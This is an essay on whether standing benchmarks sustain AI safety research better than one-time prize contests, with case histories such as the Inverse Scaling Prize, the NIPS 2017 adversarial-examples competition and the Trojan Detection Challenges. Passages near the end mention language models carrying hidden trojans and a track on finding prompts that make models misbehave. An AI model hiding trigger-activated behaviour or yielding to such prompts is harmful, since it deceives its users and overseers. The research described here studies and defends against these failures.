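# Do standing leaderboards sustain AI safety research better than one-time contests?

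## What a contest leaves behind, and how to tell whether research continued

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control. Funders pay for some of it through prize contests, which anyone may enter and in which the best entries win money. Some contests leave behind only the winning entries. The AI Alignment Prize paid out $60,000 over four rounds, by the round-by-round figures in *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. It ended when its organisers, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019), named the last winning articles in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*. Others leave material that people can keep using. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 rewarded tasks on which language models do worse as they grow larger, and McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) released the eleven winning datasets for anyone to use in *Inverse Scaling*.

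Such material may not keep research going after the prize money runs out. In *Towards impactful challenges*, Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023) write that many AI challenges "shine briefly and are then forgotten", and they advise organisers to turn a finished challenge into a lasting benchmark. Their view deserves some weight because all three have run challenges, but they don't report how many challenges were forgotten or what happened to the rest. Checking their claim case by case requires clearly defined terms and a fixed way of deciding whether research continued.

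### Contests, datasets, benchmarks and leaderboards

An idea contest rewards essays, proposals or arguments. Judges choose the winners, and the contest ends when they are announced. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, describe a similar but wider category, the "ideation" challenge, which includes the British Longitude Prize of 1714, for finding a ship's position at sea, and a prize for a handheld medical scanner. Judges could test whether those entries worked, but they can only give their opinion of an essay on AI risk.

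A shared artifact is anything a contest leaves for others to use, such as a dataset, a test environment, a set of trained models or a scoring program. The simplest is a dataset, a collection of examples in a fixed format. The winning datasets of the Inverse Scaling Prize contain between 300 and 20,897 examples. Each example consists of a piece of text for a model to complete and the right answer.

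A benchmark is a dataset with a fixed task and a scoring rule, so that people can compare methods. Stolovitzky and colleagues also require some way to authenticate the result. This is usually a held-out test set, which the organisers keep from entrants so that nobody can fit a method to it. In the common task framework, many groups work on the same task with the same public data, and an impartial scorer grades them on hidden data. DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted this framework for machine translation in 1986.

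A leaderboard is a public table that ranks methods or models by their score on a benchmark. A standing leaderboard has a maintainer and accepts new entries with no closing date. Part of the maintainer's job is to guard against overfitting, which happens when a method scores better by fitting the peculiarities of a particular test and the gain doesn't carry over to new cases. Marot and colleagues describe an entrant in a 2014 particle physics contest who had a program resubmit slightly altered predictions five times a day, the most the platform allowed. He finished first on the public leaderboard but seventh on the private data.

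These things often occur together, but they don't have to. A benchmark can become famous without a contest. The US standards institute NIST released a large set of handwritten digits in the 1990s, and a version of it, MNIST, became a reference problem for machine learning. *Academic Competitions* (Escalante and Kruchinina, 2023) notes that this was not really a competition. A dataset can also be used without a leaderboard. Anyone can download the Inverse Scaling tasks and run a new model on them without submitting a score.

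A benchmark's data can also outlast the platform that hosts it. WILDS's *Dataset downloads*, the download page of a benchmark for testing how models perform on unfamiliar data, directs users to a new site because CodaLab, the platform that used to serve the files, has closed. The data, the division into training and test sets, and the evaluation rules are unchanged. But someone had to move the files, and a benchmark whose creators had turned to other work might have disappeared.

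A neglected leaderboard can be harder to spot than a closed one, because it may stay online for years after the last person who checked new entries has left. Stored models raise the same difficulty. The Inverse Scaling Prize's page on Hugging Face, a model-hosting site, holds eight models and was last updated in January 2023. The models can still be downloaded, which is useful, but their availability doesn't show whether anyone is using them.

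### How a competition differs from a benchmark

Marot and colleagues compare standing leaderboards with one-time contests, drawing on earlier work by Xu and others. Four of their points matter most for whether research lasts.

| | Competition | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Gather many people's solutions to a problem quickly | Evaluate methods fairly over a long period, under one set of rules |
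| Duration | Limited, usually a couple of months | Often open-ended |
| Sharing of information | Restricted, because entrants are rivals | As much as possible |
| Outcome | Usually a single ranking, with one score per team | A table of all submissions, which users can sort by several scores, with code and analyses |

The difference in sharing, shown in the table, could affect how fast a field moves even if both formats used identical data. During a competition, entrants have good reason to keep their best methods to themselves, so most of what they learn becomes public afterwards, if they write it up. On a benchmark, a newcomer can start from the last person's code.

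Both columns of the table assume a task that a computer can score, so an idea contest fits neither well. It is short, like a competition, but leaves no ranking that a later entrant could try to beat. The right-hand column describes how builders would like their benchmarks to run. Marot and colleagues recommend Codabench, which they present as their own project, for hosting benchmarks free of charge. "Open-ended" in the table describes what organisers intend, and only submission records can show how often they have achieved it.

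A contest can also change columns. Organisers can run it for, say, three months, pay the winners, and then reopen the same task as a benchmark. Marot and colleagues call this conversion labour-intensive, and Escalante and Kruchinina think every academic competition should aim for it. After such a conversion, the prize, the data or the upkeep of the benchmark might have contributed to later research.

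### Grading and dating follow-on work

Follow-on work is research on a contest's question by people other than its organisers, done after the organisers have paid the last prize. How much it draws on the contest varies widely. In *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015) had an expert classify 465 citations between computational linguistics papers by whether the citing paper mentioned the earlier work as background, compared against it, used it or extended it. Only 14.6% of the citations used or extended the earlier work. The sample is small and comes from one field, but the result suggests that citation counts can overstate influence.

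Merging the two weaker classes gives three grades that suit contests:

- Mention: a later paper cites the contest or an entry and does nothing more with it.
- Use: a later paper applies the material or the idea, for instance by testing a new model on the dataset or by designing an experiment around an argument from a winning essay.
- Extension: a later paper takes the question further, with a harder version of the task, a correction to the data or a reply that changes the argument.

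MNIST is a clear example of a dataset that researchers later extended. Escalante and Kruchinina report that Yadav and Bottou reconstructed its test set with 60,000 examples.

Experts can fairly reliably distinguish citations that only mention a work from those that use or extend it. When Valenzuela and colleagues had two experts label the same citations, the experts agreed 93.9% of the time on whether a citation was important, meaning that it used or extended the cited work. They agreed 83.6% of the time when choosing among all four classes. A claim that a contest led to some use of its material is therefore safer than a claim about exactly how many papers extended it.

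Even datasets published for others to use may go unused. In *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?*, Kotti, Kravvaritis and colleagues (2021) read the studies that cited dataset papers from a software engineering conference to see which had used the data. Other studies had used 65% of the datasets, and a few datasets accounted for much of the use. A considerable share of the use came from the teams that had made the data. We leave organisers out of the count for this reason, because a group's continued publishing on its own benchmark shows that the group is still active, which we might have expected anyway.

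Whether research continued after a contest should be measured from the last payout, because until then people may be working for the money. Entries for the Inverse Scaling Prize closed on 27 October 2022, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, and the final seven awards came after that. The organisers had already awarded prizes to four tasks in the first round. Research on those four tasks that appeared before the final awards is evidence that the contest attracted interest, but not that the interest lasted.

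Papers from the first year or so after the payout also need care, because organisers and winners often write up a contest together once it is over. The paper by McKenzie and colleagues came out after the contest had closed, but its authors include the winning entrants, and it is part of the contest's own output. A contest that paid its last prize in 2019 has also had several more years to lead to follow-on work than one that finished in 2023, so a fair comparison counts the same number of years for each.

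### Why citation counts favour datasets

If a prize essay and a prize dataset influence the same number of later papers, the dataset will probably be cited more, because researchers are expected to credit the source of their data. Authors who submit a paper on language technology to ACL Rolling Review complete its *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which includes an instruction to cite the original paper behind any dataset they used. They may answer "no" if they give a reason, but systematic failure to answer leads to rejection without review. No checklist could ensure in the same way that authors cite an argument they read years ago and now take for granted.

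The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", when an idea becomes such common knowledge that people stop citing its source. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often it happens. They ran a statistical topic model over the passages in which papers cite other work, and looked for catchphrases that point almost always to one topic and its founding papers. They counted a hidden citation whenever a paper used a catchphrase but cited none of those founding papers. Across 343 topics in physics, the ratio of hidden to ordinary citations averaged 0.98 to 1. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. The more researchers discussed a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source, so the undercount is worst for the most successful ideas.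 Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in computer science.

Dataset users also sometimes omit formal citations. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) found that 21.6% of medical imaging papers that used public data referred to it only by other means, such as a footnote link or a name, sometimes because there was no paper to cite. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) still describes inconsistent citation as a long-standing barrier to tracking who uses which data.

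Together, the two rates give a rough idea of the bias. If 100 papers drew on an idea and 100 on a dataset, we would expect about 51 citations for the idea and 78 for the dataset. The dataset would have roughly half again as many citations despite having the same influence. We wouldn't rely on the exact figures, because the rates come from different fields, Meng and colleagues call their numbers for individual papers provisional, and their founding papers were famous, with 434 ordinary citations on average. Few contest essays are cited nearly that often, and many never acquire a catchphrase that a program could search for.

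Even with this bias, datasets do not always receive more citations than other work. Kotti and colleagues found that the data papers at their conference received fewer citations in total than its other papers. The bias distorts the number of citations per use, so a dataset that nobody uses will still go uncited.

Searching for names instead of citations makes the opposite error, because it misses papers that cite a database or software tool without naming it in the text. Meng and colleagues noticed that this happens often, since authors cite the tool in support of some general finding. Reading and grading the citing papers, as Kotti and colleagues did, is slower but better. For an idea, the search should also include papers that cite those citing papers. In most of the topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, around 60% of the hidden citations were in papers that cited another work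 that cited the original.

### Activity, progress and changed minds

A funder might want a contest to keep people working with its material, to bring them closer to answering the question it posed, or to lead funders and researchers to change their minds and act accordingly. Any of these can happen without the others, so even a perfect count of follow-on work would measure only the first.

Activity is the easiest to see, since submissions and papers carry dates, but it is a poor guide to progress. Escalante and Kruchinina warn that entrants may tune existing methods until the score goes up without producing new knowledge. They also list stagnation as a risk when the problem is too hard for current methods or too dull to attract anyone.

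A benchmark that few researchers still use may have served its purpose. Benchmarks become saturated when the top scores are so high that they no longer separate one method from another, and researchers then have good reason to move on. Hindsight neglect, one of the winning Inverse Scaling tasks, tested whether a model could judge a bet by its odds when the outcome had gone the other way. Larger models did worse on it until GPT-4 reversed the trend, as a comment under *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* pointed out. If researchers then stopped working on that task, we could not tell from the number of papers alone whether they had lost interest or got their answer.

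Changed beliefs are even harder to trace. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest to find challenges to its own view of AI. Alongside the essay prizes, it gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament, whose results it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". If those results had led its staff to redirect a large grant, the award would have been worth the money even if no papers followed. But Open Philanthropy could praise the challenge without being persuaded by it, so the award announcement doesn't establish whether its views changed. A revised forecast or a changed budget, with the funder's own explanation, would be better evidence.

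Shared artifacts can also change minds. McKenzie and colleagues report that their tasks helped researchers discover trends that reverse as models grow, and conclude that trends in smaller models are a less reliable guide to larger ones than people had thought. The data left a public record, but an essay that persuades one programme officer may not. A lack of later papers is therefore weaker evidence of failure for an idea contest than for a benchmark.

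## Theory: why shared materials might keep research going, and what else could explain it

Modern AI benchmarks come largely from a 1980s US military programme in which laboratories tested their speech recognition systems on the same recordings. The programme revived a field that funders had stopped trusting, and researchers in other fields still copy its methods.

### The common task framework in speech recognition

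Researchers had shared test data before the military took an interest. Around 1960 several American laboratories were writing programs to read handwriting, and each tested its program on its own samples. Highleyman and Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that when the pair tried other people's methods on the cards, one method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters got 19.6% right. Several laboratories then asked for copies, and Highleyman offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. People used the cards as a standard, although he warned that they were an incomplete and temporary one.

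DARPA turned to shared data because it had lost confidence in AI researchers. During the 1960s it gave their laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions, and they delivered much less than they promised. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a 1966 project in which a group of students had one summer to build a large part of a visual system. Funding dried up in the 1970s.

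In 1986 Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted speech research by promising to measure its results. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Wayne brought in NIST as a neutral party to coordinate the production and distribution of speech data, design the tests and analyse the results (Pallett, *NIST-DARPA Interagency Agreement*). This was the common task framework in practice, and DARPA could see from the scores which laboratories were making progress.

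One of the first products was TIMIT, a set of recordings named after Texas Instruments and MIT. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reports that 630 speakers each read ten sentences, for a total of about five hours of speech. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988 and a better version in October 1990, already divided into parts for training and testing systems.

Many researchers disliked the arrangement at first, and one compared the constant tests to being back in first grade. But Kenneth Church, a computational linguist, recalled that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. He also thought Wayne's method made the programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof", which let funders start paying for it and gave them a reason to continue.

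DARPA paid for research throughout the programme, which was not a prize contest, so we can't learn much from its survival about what happens when money stops. The most relevant detail, which Orr and Kang mention in passing, is that some laboratories joined the tests without DARPA funding, so they must have wanted something else from taking part. Orr and Kang don't say how many of these laboratories there were or how long they stayed.

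### Liberman, Donoho and Hardt on why benchmarks work

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania who later wrote about the programme with Wayne, stressed how small improvements add up. In his experience, error rates on a common task fall by a fixed percentage each year until they reach a floor, which depends on the task and the quality of the data. Most of the gains are small, and a change of 1% can be worth celebrating. If a system got 30% of words wrong and the field removed a tenth of its errors every year, the first year's work would cut the error rate by 3 percentage points, and the tenth year's by only 1.2. If every laboratory used its own recordings, nobody could reliably detect an improvement that small, and the next group wouldn't know to build on it.

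Liberman also noticed that people reuse shared data in ways its makers never expected. According to an abstract for a symposium talk, published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the most important effects of DARPA's common tasks may have been making the field easier to enter and speeding up communication. The abstract describes both as by-products of what began as insurance against fraud.

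The Stanford statistician David Donoho thinks a scored challenge is only one of the things a field needs. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) argues that research speeds up dramatically when a field also shares its data and code, the challenges have public leaderboards, and everything is so easy to use that a stranger can rerun an experiment within minutes. Without a challenge, he says, nobody has defined a task, and attention scatters even if data and code are shared. When a field has data and a challenge but no shared code, entrants can't build on each other's methods. He gives the Netflix Prize as an example of this second problem. Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million in 2006 to whoever could improve its film recommendations by 10%.

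Donoho warns that a winning method may be a set of random tweaks that came first by luck, and that competitions don't inevitably produce lasting knowledge. Other researchers have to analyse the method to find out whether any of it is worth keeping. In his view, an organiser who publishes only a dataset and a list of winners has left out much of what makes people return. But his evidence comes mainly from fields that adopted these practices and did well, and he can't know how the 2010s would have gone without them.

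Moritz Hardt is a computer scientist who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he agrees with critics that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and can mislead people about what models can do. He finds it harder to explain why benchmarks worked at all. Statisticians advise locking a test set away and using it once, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tested against them thousands of times, which should have led to severe overfitting.

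*Datasets* describes how Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar checked this by building new test sets for two image recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by an amount equal to about five years of progress. But models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. Other researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that resembles ImageNet only in size. They trained the main image models of the period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

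Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of a benchmark, and that scores don't carry over from one dataset to another. Researchers who use a well-made leaderboard after a contest ends can therefore learn from it which methods are better, and that ranking should still hold on new data.

He is less confident about language models. They are trained on huge collections of web text, which may include the test questions or something close to them, so a worse model can win because it was better prepared. Training every model on the same task data before the test can fix this, but an organiser who puts a dataset online and leaves it there can't count on later users to do that. Rankings also become less stable when a benchmark combines many tasks, because adding a few weak models to the table can change the order at the top.

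### How shared materials could keep people working

The simplest of the possible mechanisms is that shared materials lower the cost of starting a project. About 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries labelled the pictures in ImageNet, and researchers who download it don't have to pay for that work. Researchers will even accept data that fit their question badly to avoid collecting their own. Orr and Kang cite research by Koch and colleagues, who found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. In AI safety, the expensive materials may be models instead of data. To study how to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present, a researcher first needs models that contain them.

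A shared test also makes results comparable, and therefore easier to publish. An author can show with one number that a new method beats the old ones, and a reviewer can check it. If each laboratory collected its own test images, differences as large as those Recht and his co-authors found would hide most real improvements. In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) propose a common task framework for models of physical systems because they see weak comparisons and biased reporting where no standard test exists.

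*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson, who argue that when top scores are the only route to a prestigious paper, the safest choice is to improve a proven method slightly. For this reason, a benchmark might keep many researchers publishing while discouraging the few who would have tried something new.

Rank on a leaderboard is a reward separate from any paper, though it is worth very little if nobody reads the leaderboard. Orr and Kang report that Netflix Prize entrants eagerly refreshed the leaderboard during the final hours. But $1 million was at stake, so their excitement doesn't prove that rank alone would have kept them competing. The laboratories that took part in the DARPA tests without funding are better evidence, although they may have come for the data.

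For a newcomer, the hardest part of research may be finding a question that is open, manageable and interesting to other people. A benchmark supplies one, and it lets an outsider prove a result without a reputation. *Datasets* notes that a Netflix contestant known only by the pseudonym Simon Funk is usually credited with showing that matrix factorisation, a way of finding hidden patterns in ratings, works well for recommending films. An idea contest can also supply a good question, but its entrants depend on judges to assess their answers, and the judging ends once the prizes are awarded. A benchmark's scoring program can keep giving feedback for years.

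The last mechanism is the record of what people have tried. Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind the MNIST handwriting benchmark, kept an informal leaderboard on his website. In February 1999 it listed methods with error rates from 12% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network, so a newcomer could see which approaches to skip. Such a record can't easily form during a contest where entrants may not share code directly, a restriction Marot and colleagues describe. Public scores can also show the value of an older idea. Researchers had proposed matrix factorisation for film recommendations in 1998, but only the Netflix Prize leaderboard made clear that it beat the usual methods.

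### When a researcher takes up a question

A simple condition brings these mechanisms together. A researcher works on a question when

expected prize money + scientific credit > cost.

Expected prize money is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a 1 in 25 chance at $50,000 is worth $2,000. Credit includes papers, rank and the respect of colleagues. Cost includes time, computing, data and the value of whatever project the researcher gives up. The numbers in this table are invented, and the unit is arbitrary.

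| Situation | Expected prize | Credit | Cost | Gain or loss | Does the researcher work on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest is open | 2 | 3 | 4 | +1 | Yes |
| Contest is over, nothing shared | 0 | 3 | 4 | −1 | No |
| Contest is over, data shared | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | +1.5 | Yes |
| Benchmark is saturated | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | No |

While the contest is open, the prize makes taking part worthwhile. Once the organisers have paid the winners, the researcher would lose 1 by continuing. Shared data then cut the cost of continuing from 4 to 1.5, so credit alone is enough to make it worthwhile.

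In that third situation, the researcher would have worked on the question even without a prize. If the data had been easy to get from the start, the prize money would not have changed what this person did. So a prize does the most good when it funds the materials or makes them known. The Inverse Scaling Prize did roughly this, since entrants did the hard work of building datasets that later users got for free.

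Some researchers gain little from a public dataset because they already have suitable data. Others expect a credit of only 1, and they will stay away even if getting the data takes no effort, because the rest of the work still takes an effort of 1.5. This may partly explain why about a third of the software engineering datasets that Kotti and colleagues studied had no outside users.

The same arithmetic suggests a different problem for idea contests, which is that free data wouldn't keep people writing once the prize is gone. An essay needs little equipment, so suppose it costs 1.5 from the beginning and a further essay on the same question earns a credit of 1. People write when the expected prize is 2, but stop without it because the credit is less than the cost. Free data wouldn't change that, since lack of data was never the obstacle. An organiser who wanted the discussion to continue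 would do better to raise the credit, perhaps by arranging for a journal to publish replies.

Saturation lowers the credit term. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the best accuracy on MNIST at about 99.87%, which leaves 13 errors in a test set of 10,000 images. Fixing a few of those won't advance anyone's career much. In the last row of the table, credit has fallen to 1, and sharing the data no longer has an effect, even though they are as easy to obtain as ever. Maintainers can restore some credit by releasing a harder version, but that takes work on their part.

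People may keep using a saturated dataset for other purposes. Hardt describes how researchers tried out designs on the small images of CIFAR-10 before scaling up the promising ones to ImageNet. Researchers could keep downloading a dataset because it is convenient for such tests, long after anyone cared about the original question.

The condition treats credit as fixed, but in practice credit depends on how many other people care about the question, and that number can change quickly. A benchmark may attract an eleventh user because ten people are already active on it. Two equally good datasets could therefore end up with very different histories because of a few early decisions.

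### Four other explanations for continued research

Suppose research does continue after a contest that left a benchmark behind. The shared materials may have had little to do with it.

Questions whose answers a computer can score may attract research with or without shared materials. If so, work on the question should have been under way before the contest, and similar questions without a public dataset should have done about as well. Handwriting recognition fits the first prediction, since several laboratories were working on it before Highleyman mailed any punch cards. This explanation is hard to rule out because organisers build benchmarks for questions that already have measurable answers and ask for essays on the rest. Any difference in results between the two kinds of contest could therefore come from the kind of question.

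Research might also continue because organisers or funders kept paying for it. If so, most of the work should come from groups with grants and fall away when the grants end. Funding could explain DARPA's programme and the rise of deep learning, the family of methods that took over image recognition after 2012. Donoho believes that shared data, code and challenges could have produced many of the same gains with other methods. But in a footnote he describes thousands of hires at very high salaries and billions of dollars spent on computing, and he thinks other methods would have improved similarly with the same investment. This leaves unclear how much of the progress came from the money alone.

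A benchmark can also sustain research by attracting funding. Church argued that measured progress persuaded DARPA to keep paying. In that case the shared tests did cause the later research, but only by bringing in more money, so a benchmark would not replace further grants.

The third rival explanation is growth of the whole field. If it is right, work on the contest's question should grow at the same rate as work in the rest of the field. Suppose 20 papers used a dataset in its first year and 60 did so in its fourth. If the field also tripled over those years, the dataset's share of the field's papers stayed the same. AI research has grown so much that almost any count of papers from the past decade will show an increase, so a share is much more informative than a total.

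Finally, the difference may come from counting citations, since papers cite datasets more readily than ideas. If so, the gap between idea contests and benchmarks should shrink when it is judged by reading the later papers closely instead. The bias estimated earlier, roughly three to two, would explain some of the gap, but not a dataset with fifty times as many citations.

The Netflix Prize shows how these explanations overlap. Netflix announced the winner in September 2009 and later cancelled a planned second contest, after researchers identified some of its supposedly anonymous customers and lawsuits followed. *Datasets* says the contest fuelled academic interest in recommendation methods for years. Netflix had stopped offering prizes, so its prize money can't account for the later work. But online shops badly wanted better recommendations, the task was easy to score, and machine learning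 was growing fast. The shared ratings probably helped, but we can't tell how much from this one contest.

A case would be more convincing if unpaid outsiders did the work and the topic's share of the field's papers rose only after the data was released. It would be stronger still if research on a similar question without shared data had died down over the same years.

### The argument for benchmarks in AI safety

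Isabella Duan argued for safety benchmarks in *Race to the Top*, a summary of a longer post, when benchmarks were common in most of machine learning but still rare in AI safety. She wrote that they would let the field track its progress and direct resources to the most productive work, and that auditors and regulators could use them to examine advanced systems. Her argument closest to the entry condition was that a safety benchmark would let researchers, especially in China, earn ordinary scientific credit for safety work. One commenter on the post added that benchmarks would probably make the field easier to enter, and another pointed to SafeBench, a contest then offering up to $500,000 for benchmark ideas.

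Duan expected that too few people would build good benchmarks without encouragement. One reason, based on the entry condition, may be that the builder bears the full cost of 4, which lets others enter at a cost of 1.5 and get most of the benefit. She wanted governance specialists to organise prizes and competitions for benchmarks and to create independent institutions to house the work. If research is to last, the institutions matter at least as much as the prizes and competitions, because someone has to maintain a benchmark after a prize has paid for its creation.

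The main objection is that nobody yet knows how to score some of the questions that matter most. Duan herself named honesty and power-seeking as traits that researchers needed to clarify before they could measure them. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that models' scores, together with additional assumptions, imply the conclusion someone wants to draw. A narrow conclusion needs only modest assumptions. For example, test scores can predict how often a model will misread new digits from the same source if the test images are a large random sample and the model's makers didn't train on them. To conclude that a model is honest from its score on a set of questions about honesty, one must also assume that the questions capture what honesty is and that the model behaves the same way elsewhere, and both assumptions are disputed.

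If the five mechanisms work, a bad benchmark could do harm, because they'll draw people towards whatever it measures, including a poor substitute for honesty. *Position* (2026) argues that machine learning as a whole has this problem, and that the field should value ideas above small gains on a leaderboard. It cites evidence that the choice of test set often decides which model looks best. That is hard to reconcile with Hardt's stable rankings, though his examples come mostly from image recognition, and he expects less stability from benchmarks that combine many tasks. The warning carries more weight for safety research, where many of the models of interest are language models.

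Scoring may also get harder as models improve. Hardt notes that once models are more capable than the people who grade them, researchers start to run out of ways to test them. Using other models as graders helps only to a limited extent. Their scores are biased towards their own output. And for models at least as good as the grader, which are the kind safety researchers worry about most, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

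For such questions, someone has to do the conceptual work first, and idea contests reward that work. An essay that gave researchers a usable definition of power-seeking could make a benchmark possible several years later.

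## Records of safety contests that released data or benchmarks

In 2017 Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, ran a competition on adversarial examples at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) call resistance to such inputs an important part of AI safety, because attackers might one day use similar weaknesses to take control of very powerful systems.

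The table compares this contest with two later ones that also released material for others to use, the Inverse Scaling Prize and SafeBench. The non-profit Center for AI Safety ran SafeBench to reward people for building benchmarks. The figures come from the organisers.

| | NIPS 2017 | Inverse Scaling Prize | SafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to entries | July to 1 October 2017 | 27 June to 27 October 2022 | 25 March 2024 to 25 February 2025 |
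| Prize money | No cash prize mentioned | $250,000 on offer, about $55,000 awarded | $250,000 awarded |
| Entries | 263 programs in the final round | 99 over two rounds | Nearly 100 |
| Material released | 1,000 photographs | 11 datasets | 8 benchmarks |
| Where it is | IEEE DataPort has an entry but no files | The project's website, with older versions of some datasets on Hugging Face | Public, on GitHub by default |

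### Photographs from the NIPS 2017 competition

A fixed test is a poor way to evaluate defences against adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues point out that a defence may withstand every attack its inventor thought of and fail against the next one, so they designed their contest to give independent teams a reason to beat each other. Entrants submitted programs instead of predictions. The organisers ran every attack on the same set of images and gave the altered images to every defence. A defence earned a point for each image it classified correctly, and an attack earned a point for each mistake it caused.

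The winning defence correctly classified 95.3% of the altered pictures (691,044 of about 725,000), but only 11.8% of those produced by the attack that was most effective against it. The best result by this stricter measure was 53.6%, from an entry that finished 24th. The problem was therefore still far from solved when the contest ended, and researchers could still earn credit by working on it.

Keeping the contest going would have been much harder than sharing its photographs. The final round drew 156 attacks and 107 defences, and the organisers used 100 cloud machines to run them. To rank one more defence fairly, they would have had to rerun all the working attacks against it. However, anyone who downloads the photographs has to find their own attacks and defences.

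The organisers wanted images that ordinary ImageNet classifiers could handle, so that entrants didn't have to build a classifier first. They also wanted images that weren't in any public dataset, since entrants might already have fitted their models to public ones. They therefore collected new photographs, labelled them with a trained classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave entrants 1,000 images for developing their programs and kept 5,000 secret for the final scoring.

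The contest's images were still in use almost nine years after the final deadline. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) uses them for two of the three kinds of system it examines. For most of its attack tests, it uses 500 images that the model classified correctly before anyone altered them. Hamner's *NIPS 2017*, a catalogue entry on the data-sharing site IEEE DataPort, describes the development images but has no files to download.

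We doubt that the contest's photographs did much to sustain this research. Researchers had been publishing attacks and defences for years before the contest, as we'd expect if the question attracts people because a computer can score the answers. Machine learning as a whole has also grown enormously since 2017. And a researcher without these photographs could easily have taken a thousand others from ImageNet. The set probably helps mainly by making papers that use it easier to compare.

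We also can't learn much from this case about what happens when prize money stops, since the organisers don't mention any in their account. The 263 programs submitted do suggest that cash isn't necessary to attract entries. People may have entered for the chance to rank highly at a major conference.

### Game recordings and models with trojans

Two other NeurIPS contests depended on material that would be harder to replace. MineRL BASALT, which ran in 2021 and 2022, set tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as building a house that suits the village around it. No simple program can score these tasks, so people compared recordings of the agents and chose the better one. The organisers later released nearly 14,000 videos of human players doing the tasks and more than 3,000 of these comparisons.

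Few laboratories could easily collect so many recordings themselves. But the recordings save researchers only part of the work, because someone still has to watch and judge each new agent. In 2022 OpenAI also released a model that had learned to play Minecraft from online videos, and later work on Minecraft agents may owe more to that model than to the contest.

The Trojan Detection Challenges of 2022 and 2023 gave entrants models that contained trojans. The second challenge moved to language models and added a track on finding prompts that make the models misbehave. In 2024 several of its organisers published HarmBench, a benchmark for comparing methods of finding such prompts.

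The organisers built HarmBench themselves, so its publication isn't follow-on work. Papers by outsiders who use it would be evidence of the benchmark's influence, but only indirect evidence of the contest's. Funding is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the US government was paying for trojan research through its TrojAI programme during the same years.

### What the Inverse Scaling Prize collected

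The Inverse Scaling Prize allows a better test because it offered a lot of money and then stopped. It advertised up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes and nothing higher. At the advertised rate, that comes to $55,000, less than a quarter of the money on offer.

McKenzie and colleagues explain that larger models did worse on many of the tasks, but that these tasks did not show the effect would matter enough in the real world. According to the Inverse Scaling Prize's announcement of its second-round winners, no entry revealed a robust, major long-term problem that deserved the grand prize. So the contest fell short of its organisers' highest hopes, but they still had eleven datasets to publish.

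Holding two rounds gave entrants a chance to improve their work. The first round brought 50 entries and four prizes. Before the second deadline, entrants received reviewers' comments and results from several families of models. The second round brought 49 entries and seven prizes, and two of the first-round winners submitted better versions of their datasets. Because people could enter the same task twice, there were only a little more than 80 different submissions, according to the announcement.

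The organisers also checked the data in ways that would help later users. Each task needed at least 300 examples, and entrants had to show how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organisers then tested the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by picking examples that exploited the quirks of one public model family. Paid workers answered a sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task and agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time.

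The organisers missed some faults. In Modus Tollens, a logic task, the right answer to every question is "yes", so a model that always says yes gets full marks without reasoning. A reader pointed this out in a comment under the announcement, and McKenzie and colleagues list it as a limitation. Another reader found that replacing the word "sentences" with "inputs" in the instructions for a different task corrected a model's answer, so unclear wording may have caused some of the failure. Both readers could check the organisers' work because the examples were public.

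### How the trends changed with larger models

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran all eleven tasks on PaLM, a family of Google language models. The largest PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and was much larger than any model in the contest. Its training used about four and a half times as much computing as that of Chinchilla, the most heavily trained of the models Wei and colleagues compared it with.

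PaLM kept getting worse with size on only four of the eleven tasks. Its accuracy fell and then rose again on six, a pattern Wei and colleagues call U-shaped scaling, and rose throughout on the last one.

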